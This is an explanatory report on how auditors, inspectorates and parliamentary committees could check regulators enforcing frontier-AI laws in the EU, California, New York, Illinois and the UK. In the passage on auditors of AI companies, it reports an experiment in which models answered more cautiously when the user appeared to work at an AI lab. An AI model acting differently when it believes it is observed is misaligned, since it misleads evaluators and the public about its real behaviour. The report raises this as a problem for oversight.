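# Independent audits of AI regulators: checking whether frontier-model rules are enforced

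## The rules for frontier models, who enforces them, and what an audit of the enforcer asks

In an independent audit of an AI regulator, an outside public body checks whether the regulator does what the law, or an order from its own government, requires. Many countries have bodies that could do this. The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the UK National Audit Office have both spent decades examining public agencies, including some that regulate other industries. Auditors call this performance auditing, to distinguish it from checking whether an agency's accounts are accurate.

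Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawmakers in Europe and several US states have recently put legal duties on those companies. A legislature or government writes the rules. A regulator, meaning any public body that applies the rules to companies, finds out whether they comply and acts if they do not. An audit body checks the regulator. In California, for instance, a developer must report certain serious incidents to a state emergency office, and the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to. An auditor would ask whether the office reads the reports and whether the Attorney General follows up when large developers fail to report.

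An auditor of the regulator uses the company's conduct only as evidence of how well the regulator enforced the rules. When a developer breaks the law by failing to report an incident, the regulator may have done nothing wrong if it had no reasonable way to find out.

### Auditing a company is a different job

"AI audit" usually means an audit of a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", plus evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would be private firms and non-profits with secure access to confidential material, including model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on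 what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and think levels three and four are not yet feasible.

An auditor of a regulator starts from the regulator's legal duties, works mainly through its files, and reports to a parliament or a government. The audit does not directly assess whether a given model is safe. A regulator could do everything a weak law requires while a dangerous model reaches the market, or neglect its work for years while every company happened to follow the rules.

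Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US listed companies. This body could withdraw a private auditor's accreditation, but a lax government regulator would be outside its remit.

In Illinois, audits of developers can inform audits of the regulator. The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. From 2028, the full audit reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. If a report finds that a company was not following its safety framework, a state auditor can then check what the agency did about it. This check has no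 equivalent in California or New York.

Auditors of AI companies have run into problems that anyone checking a regulator's technical work will also face. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier company. He quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Krywko also describes an experiment at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, whose researchers kept the tasks the same but varied who the model appeared to be talking to. Its answers tended to be more cautious with users who seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but if government testers get the same treatment, their results could look better than the public's experience, and an auditor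 would have reason to ask whether the regulator had allowed for that.

### What the laws require and who enforces them

The European Union's AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models usable for many different tasks. All of these providers must document certain information for authorities and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risk" such as help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking or loss of human control, must also assess and reduce those risks. They must test their models adversarially, by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and document the tests, according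 to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

Only the Commission can enforce this part of the Act, and it must entrust the work to its own AI Office, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid model of enforcement for the rest of the Act, with member states and the Commission sharing the job. Responsibility can be split even within a single product. When a developer builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. When another firm builds a chatbot on that model, the AI Office still supervises the model, but a national authority normally supervises the chatbot. An auditor who finds that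 nobody acted on a complaint must first work out which authority was responsible for it.

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. Mondaq, a legal news service, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's help desk for the Act says the Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", which are in effect private talks with providers, and that the Office may use its formal powers where talks are not sufficient. A count of fines is therefore almost useless as a measure of the Office's work. An auditor would have to read the records of the talks to see what problems the Office raised, and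 find out whether providers fixed them.

The power to test models leaves a better paper trail, because each step should produce a dated document. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may do so if the information it has obtained is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can request access to the model, including its source code, in a request that states its legal basis, reasons and deadline. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

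*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, as a law that relies on companies to design their own risk management and lets government bodies verify what they claim. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). These large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including how they set danger thresholds, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and handle risks from using models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in that internal use. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model,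 and none may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

Each developer writes its own framework, so two developers can do the same thing and only one break the law, because only one had promised not to do it. California's statute sets the topics a framework must cover but leaves the thresholds to the developer, so a vague framework gives the Attorney General less to enforce. An auditor of the state's enforcement would therefore need to read each company's framework as part of the legal standard.

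Only the Attorney General can seek the chapter's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no report is in breach but cannot be fined under the chapter, so an auditor would be wrong to count the case as a missed penalty. The chapter's text also seems to provide little for the "verify" part of "trust but verify." The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. State officials get no equivalent to the AI Office's power to demand access to a model, so they must rely on whatever general investigative powers they already have.

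New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's definitions, thresholds and most of its duties, but makes some requirements stricter. California's law requires developers to describe how they "approach" the ten topics, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one. That difference could decide whether a vague framework counts as a breach. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the regime, make rules and charge large developers for its costs. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that this gives a financial regulator authority over AI developers outside finance. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The new office can also fine a developer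 $1,000 a day for failing to file a required ownership statement, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | some duties January 2027, most January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency and Attorney General |
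| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit of the company | no | no | yes, from 2028 |

The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators. The government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five broad principles, including safety and fairness, and left these regulators to apply them within their own fields, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority for financial firms, and the medicines regulator for medical devices. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but does not regulate the companies that make them. Because Britain has no frontier statute to enforce, an auditor there would ask whether each regulator has acted on the principles and whether any of them considers the developer of the underlying model its responsibility.

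### Three gaps

An auditor can fault a regulator in three separate ways, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ. Suppose a government sets up a Model Safety Office and gives it a binding directive to finish ten tasks within a year. One task is to publish a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Another is to clear no model for use in public hospitals until an outside laboratory has repeated that test. A third is to penalise developers who report serious incidents late. At the end of the year, the Office tells parliament that it has completed nine of the ten.

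The implementation gap is the difference between what a directive orders agencies to do and what they have verifiably done. The Office says it has completed nine of its ten tasks, which would make the gap one task. An auditor who asks for proof finds it for six of the nine. For the other three, the Office can produce only a draft, the minutes of a meeting and a job advertisement, so the gap is four tasks.

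During the year, the Office cleared eight models for hospitals. Five of the files contain an outside laboratory's results, one contains a signed exemption of a kind the directive allows, and two contain only a summary written by the developer. The approval gap is the difference between the conditions that policy sets for clearing a product and the conditions under which the regulator actually clears products. Here the gap is two models out of eight, because policy allows the exemption.

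Developers also missed the deadline for reporting a serious incident eight times. The Office learned of three of these failures, penalised two, and dropped the third without recording why. The enforcement gap, the share of breaches that the regulator doesn't find and act on, is therefore six out of eight. The Office also penalised a developer over an event that did not meet the legal definition of a serious incident.

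There were eight real breaches and the Office acted on three cases, so subtracting one total from the other gives a shortfall of five. But the Office missed six breaches, because one of the three cases it acted on was not a real breach and should never have led to a penalty. Comparing totals lets that wrongful penalty cancel out one of the missed breaches, so an auditor has to match the cases one by one.

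The enforcement gap is also much harder to measure than the other two. For implementation and approvals, the auditor has complete lists of the directive's tasks and the cleared models, but nobody has a list of all the breaches. The invented country has eight breaches only because the example assumes that number. A real auditor would have to estimate it, perhaps by re-examining incidents at a sample of developers, and the estimate would have a margin of error that a count of files does not.

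A finding about one of these gaps is weak evidence about the others. An agency can publish every procedure on time, hire every inspector and then inspect nobody, and a regulator that ignores half its paperwork can still catch most of the serious breaches. Published audits of new programmes will still tend to begin with implementation, because it is the easiest to document.

### Directives that loosen

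An audit of a regulator checks for excessive regulation as well as laxity, because governments sometimes order regulators to do less. In the United States, Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 told federal agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI innovation, and the federal government has issued more orders on AI since, including one in June 2026. An agency that kept an unnecessary barrier in place after the 2025 order would have an implementation gap, as would one that ignored an order to start inspections. If an order conflicts with a statute, the auditor measures the agency against the statute, because a president can direct how agencies use their discretion but cannot repeal a statute by order.

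The EU loosened its AI Act by amendment. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026. A national authority would be over-enforcing if it fined a company under the postponed rules in autumn 2026, and under-enforcing if it still ignored the new ban in spring 2027. An auditor therefore has to judge each decision against the text in force on the day it was made.

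The state laws also limit the regulator, and an auditor can test these limits in the same way as duties. In both California and New York, a false statement is not a breach if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so penalizing such a statement would be a finding against the enforcer. A developer may put its transparency report inside a longer document such as a model card, and an official who insisted on a separate filing would exceed the law. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research on AI. If the directive in the invented country gave the Office 30 days to decide on each hospital model, and three of the eight decisions took 90 days with no open question in the file, the auditor should report those delays alongside the two improper clearances.

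An audit should report both wrongful clearances and late ones, separately and with some account of the harm each caused. The two errors may well not be equally serious, since a model wrongly cleared could do far more harm than a model cleared two months late, but that does not justify leaving one of them out. An auditor who looks only for laxity will miss the delays, and the regulated companies and their allies in government will have a fair complaint about the method before anyone has debated the findings.

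### Audits of frontier enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no audit body appears to have published an audit of how a regulator enforces frontier-model rules, mainly because it is too early. The Commission has had its powers for four months and sent its first formal requests for information in late August. California's law is eleven months old, New York's has not taken effect, and the Illinois duties that would create most of a regulator's work begin in 2028. Performance auditors generally need a number of finished cases to examine, and there are few or none.

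The first official reports are not due until January 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting yearly on incidents and its Attorney General on whistleblowers. New York's office must begin its yearly reports in January 2028. The incident and whistleblower figures must be anonymised and aggregated, so readers will see how many reports came in but not whether officials handled any of them properly. Both states also exempt the underlying incident reports from their public records laws. Journalists and academics, who often do the first rough audit of a new regulator, will therefore have trouble doing it here, which makes an official auditor with legal access to the files more important.

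The European Commission is scheduled to review its own AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for frontier models. Under the Commission's *Article 112*, in the version that predates the 2026 amendments, it must evaluate by 2 August 2028 how well the Office functions and whether it has enough powers and resources. An assessment of the AI Act's enforcement as a whole is due by August 2031. Both go to the European Parliament and the Council, so outsiders will have findings they can challenge. For now, evidence on how to check a regulator has to come from audits of other AI directives and from fields such as aviation and environmental law, where auditors have examined regulators' long case records.

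## Which bodies can check a regulator

Nobody has yet audited the enforcement of frontier-model rules, for lack of finished cases to examine. Most governments already have several bodies with a legal right to examine a regulator's work, although nobody designed them with AI in mind. These bodies differ in who can start a check, who receives the result, and whether anyone has to act on it.

| Checker | Who starts a check | Who receives the result | Can it compel change? |
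|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme audit institution | the auditor, or the legislature | the legislature | no |
| Inspector general (US federal agencies) | the inspector general, often after a request | the agency's head and Congress | no |
| State or city auditor | the auditor or the legislature, depending on the place | the legislature or council, and the public | no |
| Parliamentary committee | the committee | parliament and the government | no |
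| Ombudsman | a member of the public, or the ombudsman | the complainant, the agency and parliament | rarely |
| Purpose-built inspectorate | a complainant, or the inspectorate | the regulator and the public | no, but it may be able to go to court |
| International peer review | usually the government under review | that government | no |
| Outside researchers | the researchers | the public | no |

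The last column makes these bodies look weaker than they are, because a regulator that rejects an auditor's recommendation usually has to explain why in public to the legislators who vote on its budget. Still, most of these bodies can do little if the regulator is willing to accept the embarrassment.

### Auditors, inspectors general and ombudsmen

The US Government Accountability Office does most of its work at the request of congressional committees or because a statute requires it, though its head can also start an audit. The UK National Audit Office chooses its own subjects, and a committee of MPs then questions senior officials about its findings. British law bars the office from questioning the merits of policy objectives. If ministers decided that AI regulators should intervene as little as possible, the office could examine how well the regulators worked within that policy, but could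 not report that the policy was a mistake.

An inspector general works inside a single US federal agency and often knows its files better than a visiting auditor does. Inspectors general choose their own audits, and the head of the agency cannot stop one, with a few exceptions that mostly concern national security. When an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the agency head has seven days to pass the report to Congress.

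Federal watchdogs are of little use for checking enforcement of the frontier-model statutes passed in the US so far, because those are state laws. Congress's auditors have no general authority over how a California office enforces a California statute. The job falls to state auditors, who differ in how freely they can act. The California State Auditor works mainly on audits that a joint committee of the legislature approves or a statute requires. In Illinois, the Auditor General carries out performance audits mostly when the legislature directs them. New York's State Comptroller, who is elected statewide, could audit the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services without a request from the legislature. The Comptroller has already examined how a New York City agency enforces the city's law on AI hiring tools. City auditors do similar work on city departments, so they could check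 enforcement where a city passes its own AI rules.

An ombudsman investigates complaints from people who think a public body has treated them badly. For an AI regulator, the typical case would be a person or small firm whose complaint about a model went unanswered. Each investigation is narrow, but several similar ones can show that a regulator habitually ignores complaints. The ombudsman also does not have to wait for a legislature to take an interest.

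Outside researchers can start an audit whenever they like and publish whatever they find, but nobody has to give them the files. Often their best way to change anything is to give their evidence to a body with formal powers.

### The European Union, where the regulator is the Commission

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and every reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Auditors who are unhappy with a national regulator can usually take their findings to the ministry above it, but the only body above the AI Office is the Commission itself, the EU's executive.

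The amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, gave the Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model and over those inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). When the Office inspects the companies behind those systems, its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff.

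The European Court of Auditors is the EU's supreme audit institution. Despite its name, it is not a court and cannot issue binding orders. It chooses its own audits and reports to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Its 2020 report on the Commission's enforcement of merger and antitrust rules concluded that the Commission needed to watch markets more actively. That report is probably the nearest precedent for an audit of the AI Office, since there too the Commission was both investigator and judge.

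In *Enforcing EU law* (2024), the European Court of Auditors examined how the European Commission deals with member states that break EU law. The Commission writes formally to the government concerned, then sets out its legal case, and may finally go to the Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties. The Commission opened more than 9,000 infringement cases between 2012 and 2023, according to the auditors' press release (reprinted in IEU Monitoring, 2024). Few ended in penalties, and some governments left a breach in place for years despite them. The auditors found that the Commission had improved but still took too long to close cases. Half of its checks on national laws took longer than its own benchmarks. The European Commission (2024) accepted nine of the ten recommendations, though it was not obliged to accept any (Grant Thornton, *The European Commission must speed up enforcement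 of EU law*).

The Court of Auditors continues to examine enforcement. Its 2026 work programme includes an audit of how well the Commission enforces the single market for services. An audit of the AI Office would be an ordinary extension of that work once the Office has enforcement work to audit.

The European Ombudsman, whom the Parliament elects, investigates EU bodies for maladministration, including delay, failure to answer and breaches of rules. Any EU resident or company with a registered office in the EU can complain for free, and the Ombudsman can also open an inquiry without a complaint. If the Commission rejects the Ombudsman's recommendations, the Ombudsman can do no more than send a special report to the Parliament. A firm could write to the Ombudsman if it thinks the AI Office has delayed dealing with its complaint.

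The Parliament has the strongest sanction, dismissing the entire European Commission by a two-thirds vote, but a majority seems very unlikely to use it over a neglected complaint about a language model. Its everyday powers are more useful. Members question commissioners, vote on the budget, and decide each year whether to approve the Commission's past spending, a step called discharge. To help them, the Commission sends them a summary of its internal audits, most recently the *Annual report to the Discharge Authority on internal audits* (2026). Since the 2026 amendments, the Act has required adequate resources for the AI Office, subject to the normal budget process, so members can cite a legal standard if the Office is short of staff.

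A quarter of the Parliament's members can also ask for a temporary committee of inquiry into alleged failures to apply EU law. One committee spent about a year on the diesel emissions scandal and reported in 2017. It criticised both the Commission and national authorities for weak enforcement of the ban on devices that cheat emissions tests. The politicians on the committee did much of what an auditor would do, taking evidence on a regulator's failure to oversee others and publishing their findings.

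Only the Court of Justice can bind the Commission. If the Commission fines the provider of a general-purpose model, the Court can review the fine in full and cancel, reduce or increase it. National judges have a much smaller role. Where a country's law requires a judge to authorise an on-site inspection by the AI Office, the judge may check that the inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary.

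The remedy is much weaker when the Commission does nothing. The EU treaties allow a lawsuit for failure to act, but the claimant must first call on the Commission to act and then wait two months, and a reasoned refusal normally ends the claim. National governments and the Parliament can bring such a case fairly easily, but a private person must show that the Commission owed them a decision. The Court has also long held that citizens cannot force the Commission to start infringement proceedings against a government. So although a company with good lawyers can contest excessive enforcement, weak enforcement will mostly come to light if an auditor, the Ombudsman or the Parliament looks for it.

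The 2026 amendments make up for some of this. A national authority that suspects a breach by an AI system under the AI Office's sole authority can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has four months to say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. If it goes ahead, it should also report major steps such as a fine or a recall, according to the recitals to the final text (Council of the EU, 2026). The national authority would then hold written reasons for each refusal, which an auditor could get without going through the Commission. The deadline applies to requests about AI systems, such as a developer's own chatbot. National authorities can also ask the Office to act against a model, but the Act sets no deadline for the answer.

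The Office must also publish its decisions on these systems when it finds a breach, accepts binding commitments from a company or closes a case without finding a breach. This duty does not seem to cover decisions not to open a case, which are the ones an auditor would most want explained.

The amendments did not change the evaluation of the AI Office due in 2028. Its main weakness is still that the Commission will be evaluating itself, and the paragraph that orders the evaluation does not require the Commission to publish the result. The Commission must publish a wider review of the Act by August 2029, which must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to fix any shortcomings in enforcement. If the review led to such an agency, the EU's frontier regulator would for the first time be separate from the Commission, which could then check it from outside.

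Two advisory bodies also follow the Office's work closely. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, can offer opinions on enforcement and on these evaluations on its own initiative. The Office provides its secretariat and prepares its agenda. The Commission selects the experts on the scientific panel, who must be independent of AI companies and may not take instructions from anyone. Their task is to support enforcement, and the Act does not ask them to assess how well the Office enforces the rules.

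The Commission in turn checks the national authorities that enforce the rest of the Act. Every two years, each government must report how much money and staff its authorities have and whether that is enough. The Commission passes these reports to the AI Board, where governments discuss their own assessments. Governments must also report every year on the fines they have imposed. If a country understaffs its AI authority, the Commission's strongest response is an infringement case, the procedure that the Court of Auditors found too slow.

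### A purpose-built inspectorate

The UK's Office for Environmental Protection checks whether ministers, regulators and other public authorities in England and Northern Ireland follow environmental law. Parliament set it up under the Environment Act 2021 to do part of the policing of environmental law that the European Commission did before the UK left the EU. It does not oversee the companies that those authorities regulate.

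Anyone can complain for free to the UK's Office for Environmental Protection (OEP), which can also investigate without a complaint. If the OEP suspects that an authority has seriously failed to comply with environmental law, it sends an information notice describing the suspected failure and asking for an explanation. If the evidence then satisfies the OEP that there was a serious failure, it can issue a decision notice setting out the steps the authority should take. The authority must reply to each notice, normally within two months, but it doesn't have to agree.

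The Office can then apply to the High Court for an environmental review, but only the judge can compel the authority to act. If the judge finds that the authority broke the law, the court issues a statement of non-compliance, which does not by itself cancel the decision. The judge can add other orders, though not damages, and should usually refuse an order that would cause substantial hardship to third parties or harm good administration. The authority must then publish what it intends to do.

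The Environment Secretary appoints the Office's chair and gives the Office the funding the Secretary considers reasonably sufficient. The Office must state in its annual accounts whether the money was enough. The Secretary also runs the environment department, Defra, which is one of the departments the Office inspects most.

The inspectorate's investigation of sewage regulation tested that arrangement. Many British sewers carry rain and sewage in the same pipe, and in heavy rain they overflow into rivers and the sea to keep the mixture from backing up into homes. A conservation charity now called WildFish complained that the authorities were failing to monitor water companies and enforce the law on these overflows. In June 2022 the inspectorate opened an investigation into Defra; the Environment Agency, which issues permits for the overflows; and Ofwat, the water industry's economic regulator.

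In September 2023 the Office for Environmental Protection (OEP) announced possible failures by all three authorities to comply with environmental law. The government said it disagreed with the OEP's initial reading of the law, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Investigation highlights "possible failures" by Government to comply with environmental law*. In December 2024 the OEP concluded in decision notices that each authority had failed to comply, and warned that they could end up in court if they did not take the steps it set out, according to its *OEP finds there have been failures to comply with environmental law*. In July 2025 it announced that it was closing the case, without having needed to sue, because the authorities had made significant progress.

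The Office for Environmental Protection (OEP) describes the changes in *OEP publishes reports on investigation into regulation of Combined Sewer Overflows*. Defra replaced its outdated guidance. Ofwat revised its enforcement guidance and took action against several water companies. The Environment Agency updated the framework it uses to assess overflows and was working on new permits with limits on spills. Some of these changes were still plans when the case closed, and the judgement that progress was significant is the OEP's own. No court ruled on the disputed reading of the law. Still, the OEP could only recommend and threaten, and it got three public authorities to change how they worked, including the department that funds it.

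An ordinary performance audit might have missed part of the problem. The inspectorate said its investigation had clarified that the law allows untreated discharges only in exceptional circumstances, unless preventing them would cost too much. Defra's old guidance did not properly reflect the water companies' legal duties. An auditor comparing the Environment Agency's decisions with that guidance could well have approved them. Anyone who checks an AI regulator against the regulator's own guidelines runs the same risk.

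The investigation took three years and began before ChatGPT existed. If an inspectorate took that long to examine a frontier-model regulator, its report would cover the regulator's handling of models that hardly anyone still used, although its findings about the regulator's procedures might stay relevant for longer.

### Parliamentary committees and missing powers

An inspectorate like this one enforces the law as it stands, whereas a parliamentary committee can say that the law is inadequate. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Its formal job is to examine the spending, administration and policy of a single government department and its public bodies.

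No law gives the government a right of access to models, requires developers to report incidents, or lets anyone restrict or halt a deployment. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but noted that it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or that anything will happen if it disagrees with the company about the model's safety.

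An auditor could not treat these points as an enforcement gap, because the institute doesn't have the relevant power. The National Audit Office might report that the institute's work suffers without guaranteed access, but whether to make access compulsory is a question of policy. The committee could address that question, and it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. The regulator would be able to require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

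The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, had reached a similar conclusion in September. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* explains that UK regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block a release they consider unacceptably risky. The two committees seem to differ over who should set the standard. The human rights committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single AI regulator that would both set policy and enforce it. The business committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable and the regulator to enforce those limits. The business committee's arrangement would be easier to audit, because the auditor could compare the regulator's decisions with a standard the regulator had not written.

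A third committee, the Treasury Committee, did find an unused power when it asked in January 2026 whether financial regulators were doing enough about AI. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England can investigate outside companies that provide critical services to the financial sector, including AI suppliers, but only if the government has designated those companies. More than a year after this regime began, the government had designated none, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms*. An auditor who counted the regulators' investigations under the regime would have found none and wrongly blamed the regulators instead of the government.

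The Treasury Committee can make recommendations but cannot impose legal obligations, as the law firm HFW points out in *AI in financial services*. It can reliably get a reply, though: the Treasury, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority all responded, and the committee published their responses in April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). By convention, the government replies to a Commons committee's report within about two months, so its reply to the November report should come early in 2027.

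### Review by foreign regulators

Nuclear regulators let their foreign counterparts examine them. The International Atomic Energy Agency organises these reviews at the request of the country being reviewed. The national regulator first assesses itself against the agency's safety standards. A team made up largely of senior regulators from other countries then visits, usually for one or two weeks, to interview staff, read documents and watch inspections. The team makes a recommendation wherever the regulator or the law falls short of one of the agency's requirements, makes a suggestion where there is only room to improve, and records good practices for others to copy. It does not give an overall mark. A follow-up team returns some years later to see what the country has done.

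After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator and then invited an outside review. The review team visited in January 2016 and found, among other things, that the legal framework made inspections too rigid. It recommended giving inspectors a formal right to enter any facility at any time. Japan amended its law in 2017, and a new inspection system began in April 2020. The team could not force these changes, but its findings gave the regulator expert support for powers that only the Japanese parliament could grant.

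When reviews are by invitation, a country can choose not to have one. EU law prevents this for member states by requiring an international review of their nuclear safety framework at least every ten years. Reviewers also know that their own agencies will be reviewed one day, which may make them more polite than an auditor would be.

Peer review of AI regulators would be difficult because few countries have a frontier-model regulator, and there seems to be no agreed standard for one. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, do much the same job everywhere, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards describe what they should be able to do. The Commons business committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. A convention with specific duties for governments would give reviewers a standard to measure regulators against.

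The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would check private auditors of AI developers, not public regulators. It would set standards for those auditors, test their work, and fine them or refer them for enforcement over serious violations. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government could capture it. By disciplining careless auditors, it could also indirectly give public regulators better evidence. Illinois officials, for example, are due to receive private audits, and if those are careless, the officials may miss breaches through no fault of their own.

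## Turning a national directive into requirements that can be checked

Anyone checking a regulator first needs a list of what the regulator has to do, and a directive rarely comes with one. An executive order on AI can run to dozens of pages, and a single paragraph may mix a statement of aims, an instruction to publish something within 90 days and encouragement to think about a problem. Auditors and academics therefore go through the text line by line and break it into requirements that an agency either has or has not met.

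The main published examples concern the US government's orders to its own agencies about using AI, hiring people who understand it and planning how to regulate it. None covers enforcement against frontier developers, but an auditor could break frontier-model laws into checkable requirements in the same way.

### From prose to a list

An auditor starts by finding the verbs that impose duties, which in US documents usually means "shall", as in "shall publish" or "shall review". The auditor gives each duty a row in a table and records its wording, the responsible agency, what the agency must produce and any deadline. "May" gives an agency a power rather than a duty, so it gets no row. For example, an auditor could fault California's Office of Emergency Services for ignoring incident reports from developers, which it "shall" review, but not those from the public, which it "may" review.

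*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) sorts requirements into three types. A time-boxed requirement demands a product or result by a set date. An open-ended requirement demands one without setting a date. An ongoing requirement, such as a duty to prioritise research, usually has neither a product nor a date. The table below applies these types to a few duties under the frontier-model laws.

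| Duty | Who must act | Deadline | Type | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin yearly reports on incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | January 2027 | time-boxed | the first report |
| Review developers' incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | none | ongoing | files showing who read each report, when, and what they did next |
| Tell a national authority whether it will use its powers over a suspected breach by an AI system that only the Office supervises | EU AI Office | four months after the authority's reasoned request to act | time-boxed | dated replies, with reasons for each refusal |
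| Evaluate how well the AI Office functions | European Commission | 2 August 2028 | time-boxed | the evaluation sent to the Parliament and the Council |

Anyone will be able to check the first row, but the second needs access to the office's files.

The auditor should fill in the last column before looking at what the agency has produced. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to accept whatever the agency offers, such as the draft, minutes and job advertisement that the invented Model Safety Office presented as proof that it had finished three tasks.

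The auditor then grades each row. Researchers at Stanford use "implemented", "in progress" and "not verifiably implemented". The third grade means only that they found no conclusive evidence of implementation, but readers can easily mistake it for a finding that the agency did nothing.

### Forty-five requirements

Lawrence, Cui and Ho carried out the first systematic study of this kind in late 2022. They extracted 45 requirements from two executive orders, issued in 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020, leaving out one whose deadline had not yet passed. They searched only public sources and resolved ambiguities in the agencies' favour. They also gave agencies credit for late work. For example, the White House budget office issued its memorandum on regulating AI more than a year late, and they marked it as implemented.

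The summary says that fewer than 40 percent of the requirements were verified as implemented. The detailed tables show a lower share of 27 percent, with 12 requirements implemented, 7 not implemented and 26, more than half, unknown.

Researchers could determine whether agencies had met a requirement much more often when it had a deadline. Of the 26 requirements with deadlines, agencies had met 7 and missed 7, and the status of the other 12 was unknown. Of the 19 without deadlines, agencies had met 5 and the status of the other 14 was unknown, with no confirmed failures. Governments that want their directives to be auditable should include deadlines, although the risk of embarrassment gives them a reason not to.

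Relying on public sources also led Lawrence and colleagues to at least one error. The AI in Government Act required the government's personnel office to send Congress, by May 2021, a plan for a new category of AI jobs. The researchers marked this requirement as not implemented. A year later, auditors with access to the agency reported that it had sent the plan in December 2021, about seven months late. Under the researchers' own rules, the requirement should have counted as implemented despite the delay.

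### Which agencies have to comply

One of the 45 requirements directly concerns regulators. The 2019 order told the White House budget office to advise agencies on regulating AI in the private sector, which it did in a November 2020 memorandum, M-21-06. Agencies with regulatory powers then had until May 2021 to publish a plan. The plan had to list the statutes that let the agency regulate AI, the AI-related information it collected from companies, and any rules it was considering. These plans are a very good starting point for an auditor of existing regulators because each one contains the regulator's own statement of its powers.

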